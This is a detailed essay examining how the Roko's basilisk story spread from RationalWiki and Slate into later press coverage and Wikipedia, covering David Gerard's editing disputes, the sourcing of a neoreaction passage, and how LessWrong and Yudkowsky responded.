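Bensinger suspected that citogenesis had also spread the wiki's misreading of Roko's purpose to other sites, and he gave two examples. A writer for the entertainment site Outer Places claimed that Roko wanted everyone to work to appease an omnipotent AI. A writer for *Business Insider* told readers to help the robots make the world a better place, or the robots would kill them.

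Both writers misrepresented Roko, who wanted a different design for the AI. But neither of the passages Bensinger quoted mentions giving money, which was the most distinctive part of the wiki's version. RationalWiki's article also has no killer robots, only a single machine that tortures simulations. Auerbach had also written in *Slate* that readers had better devote their lives to helping create the basilisk, so both writers could have got the mistake from him, or made it themselves after hearing the story third-hand. Bensinger presented the chain as a guess, and this evidence doesn't support it.

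*Slate*'s influence on later articles is easier to trace because of how Auerbach cut his quotations. In 2018 The Conversation, a site where academics write for a general audience, published a piece about the basilisk after news that the musician Grimes and Elon Musk were a couple. Musk had thought of a pun on "Rococo" and "Roko", looked it up, and found that Grimes had already used it for a character in a 2015 music video.

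The article's quotation from Yudkowsky begins with "Listen to me very closely, you idiot", skips to the lines about clever people with dangerous thoughts, and stops at "This post was STUPID". Auerbach's extract is the same but includes the sentences in capitals. The original comment is much longer, and both extracts omit Yudkowsky's advice to ignore acausal blackmail, which a worried reader would have found more useful. The article also puts the word "terrifying" in quotation marks in a subheading, as if quoting *Slate*'s headline, and ends by suggesting that people may already be living in the AI's simulation. The writer names neither *Slate* nor RationalWiki, but probably drew on *Slate*. Anything taken from the wiki would have come indirectly.

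The Conversation also added a dilemma, in which people who help create the AI guarantee their own obsolescence, while those who don't help risk eternal punishment. Roko had presented such an AI's arrival as good for nearly everyone except some donors. By 2018 an article about the basilisk could leave out Roko's purpose, the donors and the institute, and readers would still recognise the story.

The story eventually spread beyond the press. RationalWiki's editors list appearances in a comic, in novels and on television, including an April 2018 episode of the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* in which a programmer agrees to work on an AI because "our digital overlords" will punish those who didn't help them. The list shows how widely the story had spread, but the editors compiled it afterwards, and it isn't evidence that the scriptwriters had read the wiki.

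Later writers sometimes named *Slate* as their source. An article on the entertainment site Grunge credits *Slate* for the account of the deletion, and its quotation of Roko's regret stops at the same word as Auerbach's, partway through Roko's sentence. As recently as July 2026, the blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* cited *Slate* for what Yudkowsky supposedly said about Roko.

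One blog comes closer to RationalWiki's wording. A writer on The Last Word on Nothing, where science journalists publish essays, calls the basilisk "the serpent creature of European lore". RationalWiki has "the legendary serpent-creature from European mythology". The phrase is unusual enough to suggest that someone borrowed it, and the blog spread it further by republishing the essay as a *Redux*. But the match doesn't show who wrote it first, and the essay also covers versions of the story with time travel, which has nothing to do with the wiki's explanation. At most, the blog's writer may have borrowed the phrase from RationalWiki.

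### A scholar, a blogger and a reporter in the community

Beth Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published in *Implicit Religion* in 2018, cites RationalWiki three times, for its article on LessWrong, its copy of Roko's post, and its screenshot of Yudkowsky's angry reply.

Besides RationalWiki, Singler cited *Slate*, LessWrong's own page on the basilisk, and two comments Yudkowsky wrote in 2014. Her reference gives the correct month for Yudkowsky's reply to Roko, while the filename of RationalWiki's screenshot dates it to June 2010, a month before Roko's post.

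Her main argument was that the thought experiment was influenced by older religious arguments, and that people's expectations of a superintelligent AI could be a form of implicit religion. This resembles RationalWiki's advice to read "God" in place of "artificial intelligence". But scholars of religion had been writing about AI in those terms for years, and Singler cited Robert Geraci's 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* among others. She used the wiki mainly as an archive of documents, and nothing suggests that she relied on its editors to interpret them.

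The 2020 Freethought Blogs post relied more heavily, and openly, on RationalWiki. The wiki's editors had written that LessWrong and Yudkowsky advocated "almost all" of the basilisk's premises. The blogger, an admirer of the wiki, wrote that LessWrong's users hadn't necessarily believed the basilisk, "although they did believe all of its premises". Dropping "almost" made the users look inconsistent as well as odd, because anyone who believes all the premises of a valid argument is committed to its conclusion.

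The blogger also wrote that the AI would want people to give all their money to MIRI. Roko's paragraph was about donors who worked to reduce threats to human survival in general, though he plainly had MIRI in mind. But when a commenter seemed to ask whether the basilisk had been a ploy to get money, the blogger answered that "it was never that", because in that case Yudkowsky would have promoted the idea instead of banning it. The blogger considered RationalWiki "the definitive source" but didn't accept everything in it, and told readers that Yudkowsky blamed it for exaggerating how seriously LessWrong took the subject.

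Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, interviewed members of the community for his 2019 book *The AI Does Not Hate You*, so he could ask them about the basilisk directly. There is no sign that he depended on RationalWiki. This kind of reporting has risks, since a writer who spends months with people may come to like them, but it lets the writer check what they believe. A few such interviews would have improved Auerbach's article.

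### Gerard and the New York Times

RationalWiki's editors could also influence the press by talking to reporters. David Gerard has said he sent a large amount of material to Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, who was working on an article about Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex and the rationalist community, published on 13 February 2021. Comparing the article with RationalWiki's pages can't show how much Gerard contributed, because he could have sent Metz things that were never on the wiki.

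The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2021) discussed the article at length on his blog. He was not a neutral observer. He was friendly with the community, appeared briefly in the article, and had signed a petition asking the newspaper not to publish the surname of Alexander, who had taken his own blog down in June 2020 to prevent that. But Aaronson had spent many hours answering Metz's questions and had urged reluctant rationalists to speak to him, so he knew a good deal about what Metz had heard.

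In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson listed fourteen objections to the article. He complained that Metz had insinuated bad beliefs and motives through his choice of words and by leaving out facts that would have changed how readers saw the rest. He didn't accuse Metz of making false statements.

Some of what Aaronson objected to resembles RationalWiki's criticism. Metz presented the rationalist movement as a possible route to the far right, and noted that Alexander's blog had once linked to the neoreactionary writer Nick Land. Aaronson replied that Land was then known mainly for strange writing on AI and philosophy, and that Alexander had talked some of his readers out of voting for Donald Trump. Metz also called Yudkowsky a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher", which is similar to the wiki's remarks about his lack of credentials. Aaronson replied that recognised experts such as Stuart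 Russell had credited Yudkowsky with a central role in AI safety.

These similarities are thematic, and Metz didn't need RationalWiki for any of them. Alexander's links and Yudkowsky's education were public, and people had argued about both for years. None of Aaronson's fourteen objections concerns the basilisk. The claim that Metz drew on the wiki's text is therefore unsupported.

Aaronson made a stronger accusation two days later, in a list of questions about how the article had come about. He asked how Gerard had ended up, "according to his own boast", "basically dictating" its content. He also called Gerard an angry "SneerClubber", after a Reddit forum that mocks rationalists. His only evidence for the accusation was the boast, and he printed no answer from Metz or the newspaper. Gerard's statement is good evidence that he was in contact with Metz, but much weaker evidence of what Metz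 did with the material, since an informant may overestimate his own importance.

Aaronson's account also gives a reason to doubt that anyone dictated the article. He wrote that he had told Metz about every fact whose omission he regretted, including the rationalists' early warnings about covid-19, which Metz had told him were part of the reason for writing the article. Metz had therefore heard a detailed case from both a friend and a critic of the community, and someone at the newspaper decided what to leave out. Aaronson said he didn't know which of those decisions were Metz's and which were his editors'. To establish Gerard's influence, one would need a detail in the published article that Metz could have got only from Gerard.

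## How the story entered Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors don't accept RationalWiki as a source, because anyone can write on it and nobody is responsible for checking the result. A claim made on RationalWiki could therefore enter Wikipedia only after a source they did accept, such as a magazine, journal or book, had repeated it.

### The article on LessWrong

David Gerard created Wikipedia's page for LessWrong in 2010 as a redirect to the article on Yudkowsky. When some of the forum's users wanted a proper article in March 2014, he warned them that having one "is a curse". They wrote a short one anyway. On 18 July 2014, the day after *Slate* published Auerbach's piece, another Wikipedia administrator, Sandstein, added a section on the basilisk. Gerard began making small edits to that section the next day.

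This chronology comes from tracingwoodgrains, whose 2024 investigation of Gerard links to Wikipedia's public record of edits. The blogger strongly disapproves of what Gerard did to the article, but the dates show that Sandstein was the one who added the basilisk, which partly clears Gerard. A national magazine had just published Auerbach's article on the subject, and few publications had written about LessWrong at all, so Wikipedia's rules justified a section. Sandstein didn't need RationalWiki as a source, though Auerbach had probably used it.

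Gerard became the article's most frequent editor. In early 2015 he removed its list of related pages, and later tried to restore the list with RationalWiki as the only entry. Later that year he cut a large block of favourable text, explaining that an article "should not read like publicity material". After other editors merged the basilisk into the account of the site's history, he gave it its own section again. When a new team took over LessWrong in 2018 and announced a redesign, he deleted this from the article because no reliable source had reported it. The article now describes the rebuilding of the site, citing LessWrong's own page about its history.

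Many of these edits are defensible individually, since Wikipedia's editors are supposed to remove promotional writing and a forum's announcement about itself is a weak source. Their effect on the article's balance mattered more, because true statements about one deleted post can mislead when they fill much of a short article. A LessWrong user later recalled a friend who thought everyone on the site was an idiot "because basilisk thing", and who had probably read only Wikipedia's article. The user pointed out that the basilisk was the only discussion the article described, when it could have been one of ten or twenty.

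The longest argument about the basilisk section concerned the ban. Gerard wanted to include a 2015 statement implying that the subject had been taboo for five years. His opponents wanted it out because people had been discussing the basilisk normally before then. The two sides reverted each other's edits until Gerard lost, but he waited six months and put the statement back.

tracingwoodgrains offers this as an example of Gerard wearing down his opponents, and it is one, but the ban did last five years. His opponents also had a point, because moderators enforced it unevenly, and an accurate article would have said both. Wikipedia's articles on LessWrong and on the basilisk now both say five years. The editors of the basilisk article cite LessWrong's own page and Bensinger's 2015 post for the figure, so the forum's defenders ended up as the source for Gerard's disputed statement.

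### How a passage about neoreaction got its sources

The most serious accusation of circular sourcing concerns a different part of the LessWrong article, the part that linked the forum to neoreaction. tracingwoodgrains argues that Gerard put his own opinion into Wikipedia through a friend's book and a review of that book.

In November 2013 the technology news site TechCrunch wrote in an article on neoreactionaries that they "crop-up on tech hangouts like Hacker News and Less Wrong". For some time Wikipedia's article on LessWrong had only a similar passing remark, that journalists writing about online monarchists and neoreactionaries had mentioned the site.

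TechCrunch's sentence was accurate, and RationalWiki is an unlikely source for it, since Gerard didn't begin his long series of edits to the wiki's page on neoreaction until early 2014. LessWrong threads also support the sentence. The user who started *Neo-reactionaries, why are you neo-reactionary?* had discovered the movement through the forum, had learned from a survey that some LessWrong users belonged to it, and wanted to know how they came to their views.

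In a March 2021 copy, RationalWiki's *Neoreactionary movement* makes the larger claim that the subculture began among the technology-minded libertarians of the San Francisco Bay Area, "particularly including the transhumanists". As support, it notes that Yarvin commented extensively on Overcoming Bias, the blog that LessWrong grew out of. But it also says that he started as a commenter on 2Blowhards, a right-wing blog where the first post of his own blog originally appeared. On that evidence, Yarvin found some of his readers on Overcoming Bias but more likely began on 2Blowhards.

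In 2014 Gerard had added to that page a reference to Michael Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute for years and later became a neoreactionary. Anissimov told tracingwoodgrains that he began reading Yarvin in about 2008 or 2009, kept quiet about it at work, and discussed his politics openly only after he left the institute in 2012. He said other rationalists weren't interested in his ideas and came to shun him. If his account, given more than a decade later, is right, one employee became a neoreactionary while working at the institute, but this doesn't show that the institute or the forum made him one. Nothing indicates that RationalWiki's editors got this from TechCrunch. Gerard had been reading LessWrong since 2010 and could see for himself who posted there.

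The book is *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, a collection of essays by Elizabeth Sandifer, a friend of Gerard's since their early years on Wikipedia. Its main essay begins with critical accounts of Yudkowsky, Yarvin and Nick Land, then moves on to William Blake, John Milton and several modern theorists. When Gerard advertised the book's Kickstarter campaign in May 2016, he said he had spent the previous six months "researching, editing, copyediting and helping with the publicity". Sandifer thanks him in the acknowledgements for directing her to sources. She also cites RationalWiki's article on the basilisk, but not its article on neoreaction.

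The claim that Sandifer took her view of LessWrong and neoreaction from Gerard is an inference. His six months of work make it plausible, but Sandifer writes at length about Yudkowsky and Yarvin and could have connected them without help. tracingwoodgrains calls the essay "Gerard's masterwork", but Gerard was a researcher and copyeditor on it, not its author.

Adam Riggio reviewed Sandifer's book in September 2016 for the *Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective*, an online companion to an academic journal. Riggio wrote that Land and Yarvin were open allies of the movement, while Yudkowsky "counts many reactionaries among his fanbase despite finding their racist politics disgusting". Riggio was probably summarising the book, but didn't attribute the claim to Sandifer in that sentence. tracingwoodgrains writes that "they" got another friend to review the book, but elsewhere describes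 Riggio as a friend of a friend. The investigation contains no evidence that Gerard or Sandifer arranged the review.

Wikipedia's edit history shows that Gerard cited Riggio's review in the article on LessWrong, explaining that he was adding more reliable sources. He had helped to research and publicise the book under review, so he had an obvious interest in it, whether or not the review was accurate. Another editor should have decided whether to cite the review.

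Gerard made further changes over the next few years. He had added a survey finding that helped LessWrong, that fewer than 2% of its users called themselves neoreactionaries. He later questioned the survey's reliability, then deleted it when he gave neoreaction its own section. One footnote had cited a source showing that Yudkowsky hated neoreactionaries. Gerard replaced that source with Riggio's review, so the footnote now mentioned Yudkowsky's reactionary fans as well as his disgust.

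He added two press articles, from the far-right site Breitbart and the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. Both traced neoreaction to LessWrong, a much stronger claim than TechCrunch's. tracingwoodgrains guesses that the writers took the claim from pages Gerard had edited, and asked them about it. One of Breitbart's two writers didn't remember the context and the other didn't reply. The German newspaper said that two editors and a proofreader had read the text before publication, but that the notes for the seven-year-old article no longer existed. The guess may be right, because people who had spent time on LessWrong are unlikely to have called it the movement's birthplace. But nobody has confirmed it, and other outsiders were making similar claims by 2016.

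In 2019 a Wikipedia editor called PDVk deleted the section on neoreaction, arguing that all its sources took their content from earlier versions of the Wikipedia article or from RationalWiki. Gerard asked for proof, accused PDVk of promoting a conspiracy theory, and requested help on a noticeboard for disputes about fringe theories. The section stayed. PDVk had identified a real problem but overstated it, since TechCrunch's article appeared before LessWrong had a Wikipedia article to copy.

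Only part of what the section implied was citogenesis. Neoreactionaries did post on LessWrong, and a journalist had reported it before Gerard worked on either wiki's account. The evidence was much poorer for the stronger suggestions that Yudkowsky had many reactionary fans or that the movement grew out of his forum. In the community's 2016 survey, 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9%) called themselves neoreactionaries, and a LessWrong user had earlier put the figure at 3%.

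By November 2026 Wikipedia's editors had rewritten the section. They say that LessWrong's discussions of eugenics and evolutionary psychology attracted some people affiliated with neoreaction, citing a 2016 article on the news site Fusion. They then say that Yudkowsky strongly rejected the movement, citing two sources. One is Riggio's review, and they rely on the same sentence that Gerard had used to connect Yudkowsky with reactionaries. They also cite the survey again, now through an academic book about the alt-right that quotes its figures.

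### The investigation and its critics

tracingwoodgrains repeats at the end of the investigation that it isn't neutral. The blogger admired Scott Alexander's writing, counted many rationalists as friends and had followed Gerard's feuds for years. For the investigation, the blogger interviewed dozens of people, some of them off the record, and compared some thirty years of Gerard's public writing with his edits on the two wikis. Gerard has nearly always used his own name online and has rarely tried to have anything deleted, which made this possible.

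tracingwoodgrains's main claim is that from 2014 Gerard had three aims for the article on LessWrong, which were to link rationalists to the basilisk, to link them to neoreaction, and to remove favourable information. tracingwoodgrains concedes that the edits were "often individually defensible" and bases the case on their all pushing the article in the same direction. The edit histories show what Gerard changed, but his aims are an inference. His addition of the survey is evidence against that inference, though he later removed the survey.

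The blogger also argues that Gerard judged publications by their politics, and compares what he wrote about the Huffington Post on two sites. On RationalWiki he added the line "The truth is not in them" to an already harsh article, while on Wikipedia he called the outlet "a perfectly normal" news organisation. The comparison makes Gerard look inconsistent, but RationalWiki's editors write to be funny, so he may have been exaggerating there.

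The same investigation quotes Gerard's early doubts about the rules he would later enforce. In about 2011 he told LessWrong's users that Wikipedia was absurd to treat newspapers as reliable sources, since anyone a newspaper had ever quoted would laugh at the idea. He also wrote most of an essay warning Wikipedia's editors that people with a point of view could use the guideline on reliable sources "as a bludgeon". tracingwoodgrains thinks he later did exactly this. He clearly understood, at least, that the rule could let a weak newspaper claim into an article and keep out a correction that nobody had printed.

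Gerard declined to comment, telling tracingwoodgrains that he couldn't see it as a productive use of his time and was sure the blogger could "cobble together something" from public records. But he had often defended himself in earlier disputes. In his view, a Wikipedia editor's job was to follow reliable sources, and if none of them mentioned something, "the real world didn't care". When LessWrong's users complained in 2017 that some of the article's sources referred back to him, he replied, in the blogger's paraphrase, that this only meant he was an expert on the subject. He also denied that he and his opponents were in the same position, writing that they advocated for a group of fringe movements and he did not.

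These are reasonable answers to the charge that he was a critic of LessWrong, since Wikipedia allows critics to edit, and an encyclopedia edited only by a group's admirers would be worse. They don't address the complaint about Riggio's review. Under Wikipedia's rules, experts may cite their own publications sparingly, but editors with a personal stake in a source should say so and let others decide whether to cite it.

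LessWrong's users liked *Reliable Sources*, which received 381 points when it appeared there on 10 July 2024, a hundred more than an essay Yudkowsky posted on the forum later that month. But some of the sharpest criticism also came from them. One reader was uncomfortable with the passages about Gerard's state of mind, especially the claim that he had made LessWrong the scapegoat for everything he disliked about the changing internet. This reader thought the real explanation might involve events in Gerard's life that no archive would show. Another, who had dealt with Gerard on Tumblr and had hoped to learn why he behaved as he did, praised the account of his editing but finished it as puzzled as before, because the psychological story seemed to come out of nowhere.

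The blogger replied that the article marked its opinions as opinions, and that people wouldn't have read an hour-long account of Wikipedia edits without a story. Several readers answered that they objected only to conclusions the evidence didn't support, not to good storytelling. They were right to separate the two, because anyone can check the dates and contents of Gerard's edits, but the portrayal of him as a disappointed lover of the old internet is a theory from an opponent he wouldn't talk to.

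The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum who thought the investigation understated the link with neoreaction was willing to suppose that the two groups had once been distinct. But this reader saw a recent conference, and Yarvin's party after it, as signs that they no longer were. Gerard's sourcing in 2016 could have been poor even if the association he alleged grew stronger later.

### The 2021 restriction

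The one formal decision against Gerard in this affair concerned Scott Alexander. Gerard began working on Alexander's Wikipedia article in June 2020, the day after Alexander objected publicly to the *New York Times*'s plan to print his surname, and quickly became its most active editor. After the newspaper published its article in February 2021, another editor listed critical responses to it, including those from *Reason*, *The Hill*, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the journalist Matthew Yglesias. Gerard answered that "zero of those" were reliable sources. He was wrong about at least *Reason*, which Wikipedia's editors classed as generally reliable despite his objections.

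By then Gerard had also spoken publicly about helping the newspaper's reporter. Under Wikipedia's policy, someone in a significant dispute with a person, on the site or elsewhere, should not edit that person's biography. Other editors said Gerard was in such a dispute. He asked them to prove it with his Wikipedia edits, even though the policy also covers disputes outside Wikipedia.

Somebody then called a vote on barring Gerard from the subject. According to tracingwoodgrains, his defenders argued that a conflict of interest would require hostility on both sides, that editors should assume he would act in good faith, and that Wikipedia imposes sanctions to prevent harm, not to punish. The discussion seemed to be heading for a warning until Wugapodes, an uninvolved administrator, angrily asked how the community could do so little about such an obvious conflict of interest. The vote passed.

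The decision concerned articles about Alexander, but tracingwoodgrains implies that it also ended Gerard's work on the LessWrong article. This is plausible, since such bans usually cover related material on other pages. The editors were deciding whether Gerard was too involved to write about Alexander, and they made no finding on the accuracy of his edits, the basilisk or Sandifer's book. Most of what he had written about LessWrong remained.

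### The nervous breakdowns

In about 2021, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong stated that Yudkowsky had banned discussion of the basilisk because, by his own statement, it "caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns". The article cited three sources. A LessWrong user checked them and found that one didn't mention breakdowns and another called the story a rumour. The third was Auerbach's article in *Slate*.

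The claim had grown as it passed from one writer to the next. It began with Roko's mention of one person's nightmares and Yudkowsky's notice about psychological damage. In 2012 Tiku reported in the *New York Observer* a rumour that the thread had been removed after a reader had a nervous breakdown. Auerbach then wrote a garbled line about several users brought "to the point of breakdown". Wikipedia's editors dropped "to the point of" and so presented the breakdowns as having happened.

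The person who had the nightmares later described them anonymously through another LessWrong user. The person recalled being anxious about acausal blackmail and simulations in general, not the basilisk in particular, before and during a visit to the institute in 2009–10. By this account, the anxiety never amounted to a nervous breakdown, others would not have noticed much, and it faded about a decade ago.

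Journalists seem to have introduced the word "breakdown". RationalWiki's article instead describes people in "severe distress", which is vague but easier to defend. A Wikipedia editor who trusted an established magazine over RationalWiki would have used the less accurate version.

The sentence was hard to correct. The person who asked LessWrong's users about it wanted evidence that Wikipedia would accept, but nobody could produce a published denial. A former Wikipedia administrator replied that the burden of proof was instead on the editors who wanted to keep the claim, which is Wikipedia's rule. In practice, once an editor cites a magazine for a sentence, anyone who wants to remove it has to persuade other editors that the magazine made a mistake.

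### The basilisk's own article in 2024 and 2026

Wikipedia also has a separate article on the basilisk. In 2024 it still reported nightmares and mental breakdowns among people who had read the argument. By November 2026 it said that "reports of panicked users were later dismissed as exaggerations or inconsequential", and it described nightmares in only one unnamed person, whom Roko had mentioned. It also explained that Yudkowsky rejected the argument but worried that some variant of it might work, and it cited Bensinger for the view that Roko was arguing against building such an AI.

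The new text is closer to what happened in 2010, but its sources lean the other way, toward LessWrong. The editors cite LessWrong's own page, also called *Roko's basilisk*, twelve times, more than any other source. *Slate* is next with ten. Like RationalWiki's page, LessWrong's is a wiki page written by volunteers, and its writers had a stake in the subject. They blame RationalWiki and similar sites for spreading the assumption that Yudkowsky banned the basilisk because LessWrong's users believed in it. Wikipedia's rules allow people to serve as sources about themselves within limits, one of which is that an article shouldn't be based mainly on what its subjects have published.

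The sentence about panicked users shows why that limit exists. It doesn't identify who dismissed the reports. The editors cite LessWrong's page, Yudkowsky's comments on Reddit and a 2018 article in *Vice* for that sentence and a similar one later on, so two of the three sources are the forum and its founder. "Exaggerations" is fair, since nobody has documented a breakdown, but "inconsequential" is too strong, because 93 people reported in the community's 2016 survey that they had worried about the basilisk for a day or longer.

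RationalWiki is still indirectly connected to the article. The article cites Singler's *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* for the statement that the basilisk probably became famous through the Streisand effect, and the paper's references include RationalWiki. This doesn't show that Singler got the idea there. The paper also cites LessWrong's page, which says that the ban had the opposite of its intended effect. Wikipedia's article on LessWrong omits "probably" and states as a fact that the Streisand effect drew widespread attention to the argument and the forum, although searches for the basilisk did not begin to rise until two years after the ban.

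The 2026 text also keeps one of the oldest changes to the story. In its first sentence, the AI would punish "anyone who knew of its potential existence" and didn't help develop it, not just the donors Roko had in mind.

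## How LessWrong and MIRI members responded

LessWrong's users knew their own beliefs better than RationalWiki's editors did, but a five-year ban on discussing the basilisk kept them from saying much about it on their own site. They replied late and in scattered places, and the best-known replies came from Yudkowsky, who had caused the trouble by imposing the ban.

### Silence under the ban

Yudkowsky wanted the ban to protect readers and let the subject die out. LessWrong's page on the affair, *Roko's basilisk*, acknowledges that the ban did the opposite and that RationalWiki was the main source of information for several years.

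Yudkowsky deleted Roko's post conspicuously, and a discreet deletion might have worked better. In 2015 one LessWrong user argued that people only hear about censorship when it fails, so nobody knows how often it succeeds. Reddit moderators can remove a comment without telling its author, and according to this user, a technology forum there ran a bot that removed every post about the carmaker Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. LessWrong's page similarly concludes that people with dangerous information should be wary of suppressing it visibly. But if users had discovered secret deletions, a forum devoted to honest reasoning would have looked worse.

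Yudkowsky kept removing people after the press took up the story. In 2014 he blocked some members from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, and one of them noticed that several had taken part in discussions of Auerbach's article in *Slate*. Yudkowsky explained in *Todays xkcd* that he had heard the group was making a terrible impression, so he removed everyone he saw making more than one stupid comment. He said people mocking the basilisk were only one of his targets, but a legitimate one. Another blocked member, who had wondered for months what the offence was, thanked him for the explanation.

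### Arguing with RationalWiki's editors

In May 2012, some users in the thread LordSnow had started argued with David Gerard about how trustworthy RationalWiki was. They discussed the wiki as a whole but not the basilisk, which was a banned topic anyway.

A user called Vladimir_M described RationalWiki as "a heavily ideological website" and wrote that anyone who honestly tried to form an accurate view of the world would end up with at least some beliefs that the wiki's writers would sneer at. Gerard said he hadn't heard that one before and asked for examples. Vladimir_M answered that almost every article assumed that mainstream academic opinion, or respectable centre-left opinion on political subjects, was correct, and treated serious dissenters as crackpots or extremists. Vladimir_M said this approach works well enough in physics, but that where academics are biased, it turns the wiki's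 writers into passionate defenders of the bias.

Gerard denied that the wiki was heavily ideological. He suspected it only looked that way to American libertarians, since many of its contributors weren't libertarians. He asked Vladimir_M to pick an article rated at least bronze, and preferably silver, because he said the site had a lot of rubbish and he would otherwise just have to agree that the article was bad.

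To avoid picking an easy target, Vladimir_M criticised RationalWiki's article on pseudoscience, which the wiki's main page linked to. Its editors presented peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper before a journal prints it, as essential to science. Vladimir_M objected that journals had widely adopted the practice only after the Second World War, and that scientists had managed for centuries without it. The editors had also confused peer review with replication, in which other researchers repeat the work. A journal called *Homeopathy* is peer reviewed, so requiring peer review doesn't exclude even the wiki's favourite targets. Vladimir_M mainly complained that the article didn't help readers recognise pseudoscience practised by professors, because nearly all its examples were folk superstitions or errors from the distant past.

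Another user, JoshuaZ, defended most of the article, noting that some journals had used outside reviewers well before the war and that RationalWiki's separate article on peer review listed serious problems with the system. But JoshuaZ agreed that the article had one sentence wrong, the claim that an idea is not science if no peer-reviewed journal has published it, because physicists and mathematicians often circulate important results long before a journal prints them.

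Vladimir_M had found real mistakes, and the general charge is somewhat relevant to how RationalWiki treated the Singularity Institute. In 2012 few academics took the danger from advanced AI seriously, so a wiki that judged ideas by their academic standing would have dismissed the danger whether or not it was real. Karnofsky's later conversations with researchers suggest that academic opinion was a poor guide here.

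Gerard was also right that how a site looks depends on the observer's perspective. Three years later, another user, TheAncientGeek, asked in the same thread whether LessWrong, with its settled opinions on many-worlds and cryonics, might look as strangely ideological to RationalWiki's contributors as RationalWiki did to LessWrong's. Vaniver replied that LessWrong's users shared a view about how to think, which obliged them to take such ideas seriously but not to accept them. TheAncientGeek pointed out that Yudkowsky had called many-worlds a "slam-dunk", which is much stronger than taking it seriously.

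The argument did little to change RationalWiki. Vladimir_M's two longest replies scored 52 and 53 points with LessWrong's users, and Gerard's two answers scored 0 and 1, but those voters needed little persuading, and RationalWiki's readers were unlikely to see the thread.

XiXiDu, who had complained about RationalWiki's article on the forum in 2010, wrote in *Breaking the vicious cycle* (2014) that he had sometimes tried to correct specific problems on the wiki. He found it hard to put in the time because a correction had to satisfy the people who felt offended and be accepted by the other editors.

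### Yudkowsky on Reddit

Yudkowsky himself began to respond in early 2013, in the uncensored thread he had opened on Reddit, where he could discuss the basilisk without lifting the ban on LessWrong. He also tried to rename it "the Babyfucker". RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk* calls this an emotionally charged name for something that already had an accepted one, but doesn't give his reason for choosing it. He may have wanted a name that expressed only disgust, since "basilisk" suggests that the idea has some power. Almost nobody adopted the new name, and by 2014 Yudkowsky was writing "Roko's Basilisk" himself.

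Yudkowsky wrote his fullest explanation in the summer of 2014, after *Slate* had published Auerbach's article. Singler's bibliography in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* dates one of his comments, on a Reddit forum about the future, to 4 August. Yudkowsky gave his reasons for deleting the post and warned readers against making things up about his motives. He complained that "Internet trolls" would happily tell them what he had been thinking, though none of them could have passed an ideological Turing test on him. (To pass this test, a person must state an opponent's views well enough to be mistaken for a supporter.) He did not name RationalWiki or any of its editors in that passage.

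Yudkowsky was much more direct that November, when the web comic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk. He posted an attack on RationalWiki in the comic's Reddit forum. A LessWrong user put its length at twelve paragraphs and pointed out that nobody there had brought up RationalWiki. A moderator removed the discussion under the forum's rule about being nice and told Yudkowsky not to bring his "personal vendetta" there, but later restored an edited version.

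The first RationalWiki statement that Yudkowsky called false was that, in timeless decision theory (TDT), punishing a copy of someone counts as punishing that person. He thought the mistake "either malicious or willfully ignorant". It was a mistake, because TDT covers how an agent should choose given what it cares about, but not whether it should care about copies. XiXiDu replied on LessWrong that calling it malicious was "a huge exaggeration". He quoted LessWrong's own wiki entry on TDT and a passage by Roko to show how an outsider could have connected the two ideas. Another user gave what seems the fairest verdict, saying that Roko had described that way of reasoning without recommending it, so the statement was an error but not clearly a malicious one. In the 2021 version of their article, RationalWiki's editors discuss copies and TDT in separate sections and present the view about copies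 as Yudkowsky's opinion on personal identity.

Many of LessWrong's users thought Yudkowsky was handling it badly. One wished he would admit with some amusement that he had overreacted, and then move on. This user had read RationalWiki's article and didn't think it was nearly as bad as Yudkowsky said, though it might have changed since then. Replying to every attack also told people about attacks they would never have seen. Another user argued that Yudkowsky was in no position to complain about people learning of the basilisk from RationalWiki after censoring the subject on LessWrong for years.

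Ilya Shpitser suggested that everyone repeat the same short message to people with no background in the subject. It would admit the overreaction, say it was reasonable to remove something that made readers anxious, and compare the basilisk to Schrödinger's cat, an odd story with serious research behind it. Someone else proposed that MIRI sell plush basilisks to raise money.

A few users doubted that a better tone would help. One wrote that Yudkowsky would seem unrepentant if he joked and would seem to be taking the matter too seriously if he was solemn. A user called Jiro thought that public relations could not repair the damage, and that Yudkowsky would have to allow free discussion and deny that anything like the basilisk could be dangerous. Jiro didn't think Yudkowsky believed such a denial. When another user objected that he had denied it many times, somebody answered that a denial looks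 insincere while the ban continues.

Jiro had identified the main weakness of the Reddit replies. Yudkowsky was telling strangers that Roko's argument didn't work, while his own forum still treated it as too dangerous to discuss. He was also withholding some of his objections, so readers had to take his word for much of his case against the argument.

Yudkowsky was still partly enforcing the ban during the *xkcd* discussion. He told LessWrong's users that he had left their thread up because he felt too lethargic to delete it, and that officially they should discuss the basilisk somewhere else. He joked that the one thing anyone could deduce about future superintelligences was that they condemn people who mention the basilisk to an eternity of forum posts about it. RationalWiki's editors put the joke at the head of a section of their article.

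### The disclaimer

Within days of the comic's appearance, XiXiDu wrote in *Breaking the vicious cycle* that he hated his fight with LessWrong and MIRI and wanted to end it. He had criticised them on his blog for several years, and had published a collection of Yudkowsky's more embarrassing statements and a post about Yudkowsky's personality there. He thought he had probably misrepresented people, though never on purpose. He offered to print a reply endorsed by MIRI, of any length and content, at the top of any of his posts.

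Yudkowsky gave him two choices. The first was to add a header to all of his posts saying that he regretted them and that Yudkowsky was "a decent and honest person with no ill intent" whom selective quotation had made look terrible. Yudkowsky would then treat him as though they were starting from scratch. The second was to delete the site, leave all related discussions and never mention MIRI or Yudkowsky again, in which case Yudkowsky would stop mentioning him. If he did neither and his name came up, Yudkowsky would tell people that he had been carrying on a one-sided vendetta.

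XiXiDu stood by his offer but said that his blog also had posts about photography and mathematics, whose readers would be confused by such a header. He had already apologised and deleted the quotations and the post about Yudkowsky's personality. He then removed or edited many more posts and put a slightly altered version of the statement on the page about himself. Yudkowsky accepted this as a possible sign of good faith and agreed that only the relevant posts needed a header.

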